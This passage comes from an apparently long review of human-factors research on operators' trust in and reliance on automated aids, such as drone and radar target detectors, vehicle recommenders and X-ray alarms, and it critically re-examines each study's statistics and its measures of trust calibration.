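People with the "expert" aid still did not follow it fully. If the poor pictures gave them no useful information, they would have been right about 57% of the time when they had advice, given the compliance rates above. They could have reached 67% by always saying "target" at 75% confidence and "no target" at 25%, and guessing at 50%.

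Spain nevertheless concludes that these participants complied too much at 75% confidence, because they reported a target in 82% of the pictures instead of 75%. But when the picture is worthless, the best strategy is to say "target" every time, which is right in 75% of cases. Saying "target" at random 75% of the time is right in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Like Wiczorek and colleagues' students with their coloured cues, Spain's participants gave good advice too little weight. In combat the best strategy could be different, since firing on friendly troops may be worse than missing an enemy, but here participants lost one point for every error.

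Spain also found that people with the aid had no higher d′ than people without it (0.29 against 0.31). This doesn't show that the advice was useless, because the reported figures suggest that Spain calculated d′ separately for each confidence level and then averaged the results. At any one level, the aid gave the same message for every picture, so it couldn't help anyone tell which of those pictures contained a target. The aid would help by leading people to answer differently at 75% confidence than at 25%, and the average doesn't measure that benefit.

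### Less confidence with the same accuracy

Operators can be less confident about a coarser image even when they judge it as accurately as a finer one. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), ten operators, most of them military aircrew, searched 1,560 simulated radar images for a mobile missile launcher without an automated aid. The images had a resolution of either 2 or 4 feet, roughly the size of the smallest visible detail.

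The operators were slower and less confident with the 4-foot images, but resolution had no significant effect on their hits or false alarms. Their confidence fell significantly only when the launcher pointed directly towards or away from the bottom of the picture, the angles at which it was hardest to tell from a cargo truck.

Accuracy may have stayed the same because the task was easy. Operators found 93% of the launchers and raised false alarms for only 4% of the other images, which left little room for improvement. The truck was also less than half as long as the launcher. See and colleagues also point out that each 4-foot image covered more ground but contained the same number of trees, so the vehicles stood in more open space. Earlier research with coarser images did find differences in accuracy. In one study they cite, operators detected 94% of launchers at a resolution of 4 by 6 feet,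 but 87% at 8.5 feet.

By Lee and Moray's account, this loss of confidence in their own judgement should make operators more willing to use an aid, even if their judgement is as good as before. Advice can also restore confidence. *Aided and unaided operator performance with synthetic aperture radar imagery* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1998) reports that automatic cues pointing out possible targets made operators more confident in their decisions.

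Spain's experiment could have tested this explanation, because participants rated their confidence in every decision. The results chapter contains no analysis of those ratings, so it is unclear whether the least confident participants depended most on the aid.

### Distant targets and friendly fire

Distance can make a target hard to see even with a perfect display. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) analysed data from 29 US soldiers who used a virtual-reality headset in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. A simulated soldier walked towards them from 50 or 75 metres away, and they had to decide from his camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy.

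A box always surrounded the approaching soldier. In some blocks, the display also showed the estimated chance that he was an enemy, as either a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as he got closer.

Participants made more errors with distant targets (40%) than with near ones (30%), and there was little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate. But they may have changed the kind of error. These are results for targets in unmixed camouflage:

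| Target | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friend" answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| Distant | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Distant | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When the display showed only the box, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. Adding an estimate to the display largely removed the caution for distant targets. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they couldn't see the target well.

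They inferred this trust from the soldiers' decisions rather than asking about it. That is risky because in Spain's study, people followed the "expert" aid more when the pictures were poor but rated their trust slightly lower. The evidence that behaviour changed is also weak. For distant targets, the 95% intervals for the difference between the two error rates overlap widely, at −36 to 1 percentage points with the box alone and −21 to 15 with the dots.

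If the soldiers did depend more on the estimate for distant targets, they did so when it was least accurate. They took an average of only 3.3 seconds to answer. The estimate improved only as the target came closer, so waiting would have given them a more accurate estimate as well as a better view.

### When the software has the same poor picture

Spain's aid was equally accurate with good and poor pictures. Real image-recognition software often analyses the same picture as the operator, so a poor picture may make both less accurate. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, imitated such software in a task where students identified ships through a simulated periscope. Their aid was right about every ship in clear weather, half the ships in haze and none in fog. An operator who depended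 on this aid more as the view got worse would depend on it most in fog, when it was always wrong.

People can sometimes adjust to such a drop in reliability. In an experiment on avoiding collisions at sea, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (*Transparent systems, opaque results*, 2025) found that participants followed an aid less often on harder problems, where it was also less reliable. Harder decisions therefore don't always lead to more compliance.

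When a drone operator sees a blurred picture, how much she should rely on the software depends on the cause of the blur. If a computer on the drone analyses the full-resolution picture and then sends her a compressed copy over a weak radio link, only her view is poor, and she has good reason to rely more on the software. But smoke or darkness affects the software's picture too. The operator may be unable to tell the cause from the picture alone, so it would help if the display indicated which picture the software had used.

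A better picture can also make people rely more on advice. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) reports an experiment in which 16 military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. More realistic images increased their reliance on target cues when the cues were always right. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that image realism did not directly affect trust in the display. Advice may look more convincing on a realistic picture, but realism is not the same as clarity, and a simplified scene can be easier to search.

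An experimenter could separate trust in the sensor from trust in the advice by blurring the operator's picture and the detector's picture independently. Operators would rate the sensor and the detector separately on the short form of the Jian scale, and would see some pictures without advice. If their trust in the detector fell when only their own picture was blurred, they would be blaming the detector for a fault in their own view. They would be failing to notice that the advice had got worse if they followed it just as often when only the detector's picture was blurred.

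## Advice that is more reliable or better explained

In the radar experiments, the pictures got worse while the aid's advice stayed equally accurate. Other researchers have changed the advice itself, making it right more often (reliability) or showing more of the reasoning behind it (transparency). More reliable advice mainly raises trust, while better explanations mainly affect how hard the work feels and can make it feel easier or harder.

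### Choosing a vehicle with an automated adviser

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied both how reliable the advice was and how well it was explained. They gave 193 students and other volunteers 120 simulated missions each, with up to a minute per mission to decide which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on which vehicle would arrive sooner, be harder to spot and use less fuel, and the importance of these three criteria changed from mission to mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as a thunderstorm, also changed its figures for these criteria.

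Software called the Recommender named one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants chose a plan and judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. These were separate questions because some of its mistakes were too small to change which vehicle was better. After each mission, participants learned the right answers.

The Recommender was 90% reliable for half the participants and 65% reliable for the rest. Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as reliable only if both the plan and the information behind it were right, so the plan alone was right more often than that.

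Everyone saw some explanation. The medium version showed the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each criterion. The high version also showed the starting figure, the hazards the Recommender had taken into account, and how much it had added or subtracted for each one.

Suppose a vehicle needs 30 minutes and a storm adds 14, but the Recommender adds only 10 for it. With the medium version, a participant sees a score of 40. To find the mistake, she has to look up both figures on the map and add them. With the high version, she sees "10" next to the storm symbol and only has to compare it with the 14 on the map.

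### More trust from reliability, less work from explanation

| Measure | 65% reliable | 90% reliable | Medium explanation | High explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.30 | 3.14 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | no significant difference | no significant difference | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Time for a correct decision | 17.2 s | 14.3 s | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
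| Good advice handled correctly | 88% | 93% | 88% | 94% |

Higher reliability raised trust by more than one standard deviation, but some of this large effect may come from the instructions. The researchers told one group that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was highly reliable, though not perfect. In Spain's radar experiment, a flattering description alone raised trust in an aid, even though its performance was the same.

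The evidence that reliability did not affect workload, and that explanation did not affect trust, is weaker than the table suggests. The F value for reliability and workload (2.78) implies that the groups differed by about 3.5 points, not much less than the 4.6 points for explanation. The true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 8 points. For explanation and trust, F was below 1, so the observed difference was at most about 0.1 points, but a true difference of 0.3 is still possible.

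Later experiments with the same task did find that explanations raised trust. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested 131 students with an adviser whose plan was right 75% of the time. Trust averaged 2.60 with a full explanation and 2.41 with very little. The abstract of *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also reports benefits for trust and workload. Explanations therefore probably raise trust, though less than a large improvement in reliability does. All these experiments come from the University of Western Australia, so they are not fully independent.

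### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

With the medium explanation, participants handled good advice significantly worse when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the high explanation, reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller explanation stopped people from rejecting good advice just because the Recommender had often been wrong before.

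The scoring makes it hard to tell how much the fuller explanation changed participants' willingness to accept advice. Participants got credit only if they accepted the right plan and also judged the information correctly, so someone who took good advice but overlooked a small mistake in the figures counted as a failure. The fuller explanation may have done more to help people find mistakes in the figures.

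Higher reliability did not help people reject bad advice. Participants given the high explanation rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the 65% reliable Recommender, but only 65% of those from the 90% reliable one. The researchers suggest that people look less closely at the explanation when the adviser is usually right. This is plausible but tentative, because the 90% reliable Recommender gave wrong information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those led to a wrong plan. Each person's rejection rate therefore depends on only a few decisions.

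Reliability also seems to affect people's attitudes more than their behaviour. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which reliability affected trust over twice as much as it affected how far people depended on the automation.

### Army drone operators and a less reliable aid

A similar change in reliability had no clear effect on professional drone operators. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust for later research. They put 22 US Army drone operators in a flight simulator for an hour. The operators searched for a person in a busy civilian area while testing an aid that reported enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to check each report and confirm or deny it. 90% of the reports were right for half the operators, and 70% were right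 for the other half.

Wilson and colleagues expected trust to differ by a full standard deviation, but the observed difference was less than 0.2 on both the Jian scale and a second trust questionnaire. (The report gives a t value of 3.0 for the Jian scale with a p-value of 0.77, which can't both be right. A t of 0.30 would fit the p-value and would mean a difference of 0.13 standard deviations.)

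This is weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter. The pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting the 34 operators they had planned, and with only 11 in each group, the true difference could still be as large as one standard deviation. Operators with the better aid agreed more that the system analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. But those are two individual statements, and the overall scores, which are better evidence, showed no such difference.

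The operators may also have had too little experience of the aid's mistakes. If it made ten reports in the hour, the better version would have been wrong once and the worse one three times. Each false report took the operator only a quick look, since she had to check every report anyway. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study, by comparison, got feedback on 120 recommendations.

Wilson and colleagues found the largest difference in trust among the most tired operators and suggest that fatigue makes people more sensitive to a system's accuracy. However, they divided 22 people into six groups, so a few unusual answers could have produced the pattern. They also measured fatigue after the mission, so a frustrating aid may have made people tired, rather than tiredness changing how they saw the aid. The operators also completed the NASA-TLX, but their report contains no workload results.

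### When an explanation saves work

An explanation lowers workload only if it saves more effort than it takes to read. Suppose software recommends a drone for Dina's next search. If she would otherwise check the recommendation by working everything out herself, an explanation that shows her what to check can save her most of that work. If she would have accepted the recommendation unchecked, the explanation only gives her more to read. She also has to check the explanation if it might contain mistakes.

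Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, provide the best test of this. They gave the vehicle task to 142 students, who saw either no extra information, the final scores, or the scores with the working. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. These averages cover both:

| Extra information | Workload | Time for a correct decision |
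| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.3 | 14.2 s |
| Final scores | 59.3 | 19.9 s |
| Final scores and working | 52.9 | 15.7 s |

Students found the task most demanding when they saw only the final scores, which gave them more figures to deal with and no quick way to check them. Also showing how the scores were calculated brought workload and decision time back down, although it put more on the screen.

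But even when operators saw the working, their workload was no lower than with no extra information. Everyone in the 2023 experiment had at least the final scores, so the drop in workload from 57.6 to 53.0 shows that a full explanation is easier to use than a partial one, but not that it is easier than having none.

The students with extra information also had to judge after every mission whether it was accurate, while those without it watched a three-second countdown. Tatasciore and colleagues did not ask participants to make this judgement, and in their study a full explanation lowered workload to 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.52 with almost no explanation. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that explanations reduce workload for people who use them to check advice and increase it for people who must also check the explanation.

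The effects of extra information may also depend on whether people receive a recommendation. In the 2025 experiment, extra information significantly raised students' workload only when they had no recommendation, and improved their choices only when they had one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the differences between the effects were not significant for either workload or accuracy.

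The form of an explanation can matter as much as its content. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the lower workload to their use of symbols and bar charts, because many earlier experiments had used text. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a 2026 study of medical diagnosis with a conversational AI system, people rated their mental load at 6.87 with a decision tree, 7.34 with a table, 7.92 with highlighted text and 8.35 with a flowchart. The AI system's reliability had no significant effect on mental load but a clear effect on trust, as in the vehicle experiment.

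Another way to limit the burden is to explain the system once, before the task starts. Pharmer and colleagues told participants in a ship-steering task that their aid took account of safety, efficiency and the rules for avoiding collisions. Participants followed the aid more often than people had in an earlier experiment, where compliance was 71%. The explanation may not be the only reason, because the earlier aid had ignored the collision rules. The new aid's advice therefore made more sense to people who had just learned those rules.

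### What reviews have found

Reviews have found little evidence that explanations generally overload operators. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) examined 17 experiments, and only two found that more transparency raised workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, which could mean they were reading more closely rather than under strain. In the other, the increase was mainly in the physical demand subscale of the NASA-TLX, and the researchers attributed it to having more text to read.

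The effect on workload depended on the operator's job. None of the experiments in which people accepted or rejected a system's proposals found a change in workload. Most of the reductions came from experiments in which people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, such as nuclear plant operators who could see what individual components were doing. But plant operators noticed fewer problems in the plant when separate screens showed them what a more independent system was doing, possibly because the screens drew their attention away from the plant.

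Reviews disagree more about performance. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency reduced errors, sped up work and raised trust, but might also lead people to rely on a system when it was wrong. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. A review that small can easily miss an effect that shows up across 89 experiments. Researchers also use "transparency" for very different things, including raw data, confidence ratings and lessons on how an algorithm works, so an average across them doesn't predict much about any one display.

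More explanation is not always better. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, covers 20 papers on explanations from AI systems. Several found that explanations increased trust, but others found that explanations slowed people down or, especially when several appeared at once, raised their mental load.

### A forecast for a delivery swarm

Explanations can also cover what will happen next, as the estimated completion time did in the parcel experiment by Abioye and colleagues. The researchers used a mathematical model, which they call predictive formal modelling (PFM), to calculate the probability that the current number of drones would deliver everything by a given time. They thought this probability would be hard to interpret, so they displayed the time at which it reached 99%. If the model was accurate, the swarm should nearly always have finished by then.

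A coloured circle turned from green to yellow to red as the estimate got later. Operators could also see in advance how adding or removing a drone would affect the mission.

Operators with the forecast delivered slightly more parcels and finished 15 seconds sooner (314 seconds against 329). The cost per parcel was almost identical. Operators without the forecast started with fewer drones and ended with more, perhaps because they realised too late that they were running out of time.

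Workload hardly changed. The forecast replaced a calculation that some operators had been doing. One participant described trying to estimate the finishing time from the time left and the percentage completed. Operators did not have to check the forecast. This kept the extra work low, but it also meant that a bad forecast, such as the random numbers in the later test, could mislead them. The first experiment did not measure trust.

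### Advice that states how sure it is

A system can also show how confident it is in each piece of advice. Tatasciore and colleagues did this for about half their participants. The adviser was "highly confident" in half the missions, when it was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" in the rest, when it was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw these labels were no more accurate than those who didn't, and their trust and workload were much the same.

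Participants did pay attention to the confidence labels. When the adviser's confidence was high, they accepted more of the good advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of the bad advice (64% against 74%). They also decided faster and rated their workload slightly lower. These rates mean they were right in about 88% of the high-confidence missions, but they would have been right in 90% if they had accepted every recommendation. Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence.

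*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether graded alarms help more when the system is less reliable. Eighteen graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray pictures of bags, 30% of which contained one. A simple alarm had two labels, "Danger" and "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Each student used both alarms at a single reliability level of 70, 80 or 90%.

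With the simple alarm, students' sensitivity (d′) rose with reliability. With the graded alarm, it rose as reliability went from 70% to 80%, but fell to 1.87 at 90%. At 90%, the software alone would have reached 2.56, and students with the simple alarm reached about 2.8.

Part of the reason is that grades add less information when a system is nearly always right. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses Zhou's planned message frequencies. It assumes that a screener ignores the picture and reports an item only when the message is "Danger". With the graded alarm, she treats a "Warning" as safe, because most bags with that message were harmless.

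| Reliability | Right answers per 100 bags, simple alarm | Right answers per 100 bags, graded alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70 | 75 |
| 80% | 80 | 82 |
| 90% | 90 | 91 |

The possible gain shrinks from five bags to one. A real checkpoint would treat a warning more seriously, since missing a gun is far worse than searching a harmless bag. The smaller gain explains why the graded alarm should help less as reliability rises, but not why it did harm. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion. The result needs repeating before anyone designs an alarm around it, because each level of reliability had only six students. Zhou also excluded three of the 21 students recruited, but explains only one of the exclusions.

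The trust ratings are even less informative. Zhou compared the alarms on five aspects of trust at each level of reliability, and only one of the 15 comparisons was significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. In interviews, students with the 70% reliable system wanted more information, even if it slowed them down. Those with the 90% reliable system were increasingly willing to use a third version, which hid every bag it judged safe. At 90% reliability, that version would still have hidden three of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 bags.

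## Whether trust matches what the system can do

Better advice can raise an operator's trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

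Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and under-trust is trust that falls short of it. (Lee and See call the latter "distrust", but on the Jian scale that word covers suspicion of any system, good or bad.)

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to judge whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is the match between trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when the capability changes. Specificity is whether trust follows the capability of a particular part of the system, or its capability at a particular time.

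In this invented example, a drone's detector is right about 90% of pictures in daylight and 60% at dusk. Eve and Finn each see equal numbers of both, and estimate how often it is right:

| Light | Detector | Eve's estimate | Finn's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight | 90% | 88% | 77% |
| Dusk | 60% | 62% | 73% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The detector gets 30 points worse at dusk, but Finn's estimate falls by only 4. He under-trusts it by 13 points in daylight and over-trusts it by 13 at dusk. These errors cancel out, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would call both operators perfectly calibrated.

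Poor resolution can make operators less accurate. Suppose both operators are right 70% of the time without the detector, whatever the light, and follow the detector whenever they think it is more accurate than they are. Eve follows it in daylight and uses her own judgement at dusk, so she is right 80% of the time. Finn always follows it and is right 75% of the time. Someone who estimated the detector's accuracy at 65% in daylight and 35% at dusk would have perfect resolution but poor calibration. They would never follow the detector, so they would be right 70% of the time.

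Temporal specificity is how quickly trust responds to changes in what the system can do. If rain smears the lens halfway through a flight, an operator with high temporal specificity immediately trusts the detector less, while one with low specificity continues to trust it based on its long-term average performance.

People who generally tend to trust machines do not necessarily over-trust them. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but say this needs more research.

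### Comparing trust with reliability

The most direct way to measure calibration is to compare an operator's trust with the system's reliability. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, did this with ten people who accepted or rejected alarms about suspicious targets on a map. The software was meant to be right 50, 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and participants knew the rate. They filled in a trust questionnaire after every six alarms. The researchers converted both trust and reliability to scores out of 100 and counted trust as calibrated if it was within 5% of the reliability score, so for software that was right 70% of the time, trust had to be between 66.5 and 73.5.

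The result depends on how the researcher converts the answers. Dina, the invented operator who filled in the Jian scale, averaged 4.75 out of 7. Her answers would give these verdicts for a detector that is right 70% of the time:

| Conversion | Score out of 100 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position between 1 and 7 | 62.5 | Under-trust |
| Total as a share of the maximum (57 / 84) | 67.9 | Calibrated |
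| Position between 1 and 7, short form only | 66.7 | Calibrated |

The conversion gives the reliability and trust scores the same range but not the same unit. One point of reliability is one more right answer in a hundred. One point on the Jian scale is somewhat stronger agreement with statements such as "The system has integrity", which can't be converted into a number of right answers. How much trust a given reliability deserves also depends on the stakes, since 90% is excellent for film recommendations but far too low for parachutes.

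How much trust a detector deserves also depends on how well someone could do by guessing. If half the pictures show a casualty, a detector that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss and deserves no trust. Yet the 5% rule would count a trust score of 50 as calibrated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the trust and accuracy scales is challenging. A trust score can still show whether Dina trusts the detector less when it gets worse, which is evidence of resolution.

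A cut-off on the trust score alone can't show whether trust matches what the system can do, because complete trust in a nearly perfect system would be reasonable. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) developed cut-offs for a different questionnaire from the answers of 938 people who had watched videos about facial recognition for policing or payments. They treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible over-trust, but they didn't measure how well either system worked. They do say that users of the scale should interpret scores in context.

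It is better to ask operators how many of the next 100 judgements they expect the system to get right, because this measures perceived reliability in the same unit as actual reliability. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* defines over-trust as overestimating how reliable an agent is. But this belief about reliability is different from trust, which is an attitude. An operator may know that a detector is right 90% of the time and still be unwilling to let it rule out casualties, so experimenters need to ask about both perceived reliability and trust.

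*Trust in automated vehicles* defends a looser approach, in which researchers judge calibration from the situation instead of measuring it. For example, drivers who prepare to take the wheel because they expect a takeover request may show good calibration. This approach works when everyone agrees on what a sensible driver would do, but it is less useful for deciding whether Finn should trust a detector that is right 60% of the time.

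### Comparing reliance on right and wrong advice

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by recording how often operators accept wrong advice, which suggests over-trust, and how often they reject correct advice, which suggests under-trust. Smith and colleagues recorded both rates in the overnight sea-floor search.

These rates show how trust affects what operators do, but they also depend on how well the operator can spot a mistake. As in the radar task, an operator whose own picture is worthless does best to follow advice that is usually right every time. She would then accept 100% of the wrong advice, which looks like extreme over-trust.

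An operator who agrees with an automated system isn't always relying on it. If she sees a casualty that the detector also marks, she may have ignored the mark. For *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) ran a memory experiment in which participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, then chose again. A change of answer after the recommendation is much better evidence of reliance than agreement is. However, operators who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it than they would be in normal work.

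### A running gap

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track calibration while people worked. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in sessions that produced 144 logged steps. At each step, the software calculated:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness of the chatbot

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. A gap above a threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust. The threshold was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for legal work, where the researchers wanted the system to be most sensitive.

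The estimate of human trust depended mostly on whether the person accepted the chatbot's answers, and partly on their ratings. The estimate of trustworthiness started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general test of knowledge. It changed when a hidden observer, who sometimes made the chatbot give flawed answers, recorded an event. These are some of the steps from one legal session:

| Step | Human trust | Trustworthiness | Gap | Status |
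| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Under-trust |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Under-trust |
| 4 | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Over-trust |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Over-trust |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Over-trust |

At step 1, participants had not yet seen any answers. All 15 sessions began in "under-trust" because the chatbot's test score was higher than any participant's initial trust score. Timing partly explains the large gap at step 5. The observer recorded the flaw before the participant saw the answer, so the participant's trust couldn't fall until step 6.

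The gap between trust and the chatbot's score exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps. This happened least often in the legal tasks, which had the strictest threshold. Correcting a flawed answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust. But a correction automatically raised the chatbot's score, so the gap could close without the person becoming more careful.

Ding and colleagues identify most of these problems themselves and acknowledge that nobody has established whether the two estimates are comparable. They suggest leaving the status undefined until there is enough evidence about the task. A drone detector would be easier to track than a chatbot, because its makers could test it on pictures with known answers and use the results as the benchmark.

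### How trust moves from trial to trial

In the four-drone surveillance experiment, with its 70, 80 or 90% reliable detector, 39 people rated their trust after each of 100 trials, along with their confidence and how reliable they thought the drones were. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* uses these ratings to test a simple model, in which a person keeps a tally of good experiences (a) and bad ones (b):

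trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds an amount s to a, and each failure adds an amount f to b. For most participants f was larger than s, so a failure usually moved trust more than a success did. In one of the paper's illustrations, s is 20 and f is 50. If someone starts with a at 100 and b at 50, their trust is 0.67. A success would raise it to 0.71, while a failure would lower it to 0.50. Each success or failure changes trust less as experience accumulates. With a at 1,000 and b at 500, a success would raise trust by less than 0.01 and a failure would lower it by about 0.02.

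For a detector with reliability r, trust settles at:

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

| Reliability | Final trust if s = f | Final trust if s = 20, f = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

If trust ratings worked like probabilities, people who gave failures this much extra weight would trust the detector too little at every level of reliability. Their trust would still have good resolution, because it would clearly rise with reliability.

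The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It didn't fit some people whose trust swung up and down throughout, or four who reported very low trust almost all the time, so their ratings could hardly reflect what the detector did. The paper doesn't report average trust at each level of reliability, so it doesn't show how well participants as a group distinguished a 70% reliable detector from a 90% reliable one.

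Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, concluded that the average of such ratings over a whole session represents trust better than a questionnaire at the end. A final questionnaire may miss an early, sharp drop in trust that later successes repaired.

Trust also changes for reasons that have little to do with reliability. In the memory experiment, 75 people used an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time and rated their trust in it after each of 40 recommendations. Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and that a right one raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. In each comparison the aid was equally accurate, but its recommendation had done more harm or more good. These reactions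 make sense if trust reflects how useful the aid is to a particular person, but they make trust a less accurate guide to how often the aid is right.

Participants in such experiments also get feedback that real operators lack. In a similar drone task in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), participants learned after every trial whether the detector had been right, just before they rated their trust. A search operator who gets no reports of missed casualties could end up trusting the detector too much.

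### Errors that did no harm

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied operators of a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, who could control a pump by hand or leave it on automatic. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

A short simulation can't establish whether operators lost too much trust, because that depends on how well small errors predict large ones. The automation was still doing its job, so the loss may have been under-trust. But a harmless error may also warn of a harmful one, and an operator who ignored it would be complacent.

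Muir and Moray also found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. A fault in a drone's camera or detector might therefore lower trust in both if they share a housing.

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with a new version of the plant, mainly to test how trust develops. In the 1996 experiment, the best predictor of trust was at first faith, the expectation that the machine will cope with future situations. Later it was dependability, meaning the operator can count on the machine to do its job, and finally the predictability of its behaviour. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. The new participants also used automatic control more, perhaps because people had become more accustomed to automation since 1996.

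*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020), a doctoral thesis by the replication's lead author, gives more detail on harmless errors. Twelve male students ran the plant with a pump that was accurate, ran 10% too fast or varied at random. The displayed pump rate was accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. Three let the plant crash, which left nine for the analysis.

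Trust averaged 83.0 out of 100 with an accurate display and 74.9 with a randomly wrong one, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Yet the display had no significant effect on how much milk the students pasteurised. The pump that ran 10% too fast reduced the output score from about 95 to 91, but it lowered trust by only about four points, which was not significant. Trust therefore fell detectably only with the fault that had little effect on output. One likely reason is that random jumps in a reading are easier to see than a constant error. With nine students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of trust in the fast pump.

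### Telling operators about false alarms

Operators might trust a system more appropriately if someone told them how often it goes wrong. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images of the sea floor. An automated aid drew a box around anything it took for a mine. It was right in 83% of images throughout, but the researchers changed the kind of mistake it made. Each setting covered 50 images with a mine and 50 without. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts:

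| Setting | Mines found | False alarms | Boxes that were right | Images without a box that had no mine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 45 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

A single reliability figure does not show this difference. An operator with well-calibrated trust should act more readily on a box in the first setting and rely more on the absence of a box in the second. Researchers measuring calibration would have to ask operators separately about their trust in boxes and in unmarked images.

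Half the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block with the aid. They trusted the aid more than the other half did (p = 0.04), but they were no better at finding mines. The false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust in either group. A higher rate made participants who didn't know it more willing to report a mine, but it hardly changed the answers of those who did.

Knocton and colleagues link the disclosure to more appropriate trust, but they showed only that trust was higher. The aid did not help either group much. Participants averaged 81 to 82% accuracy with it and 84% in their second block without it. They would have reached 83% by always copying the aid.

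The instructions were also misleading. They gave the false-alarm rates as 12% or 24% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine, and the rates over all the images were 6% and 12%. Anyone who took the instructions literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were, yet informed participants still trusted the aid more. Perhaps people forgive errors they have been told to expect. If so, disclosure could also raise trust in a bad system.

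### Whether calibration is the right goal

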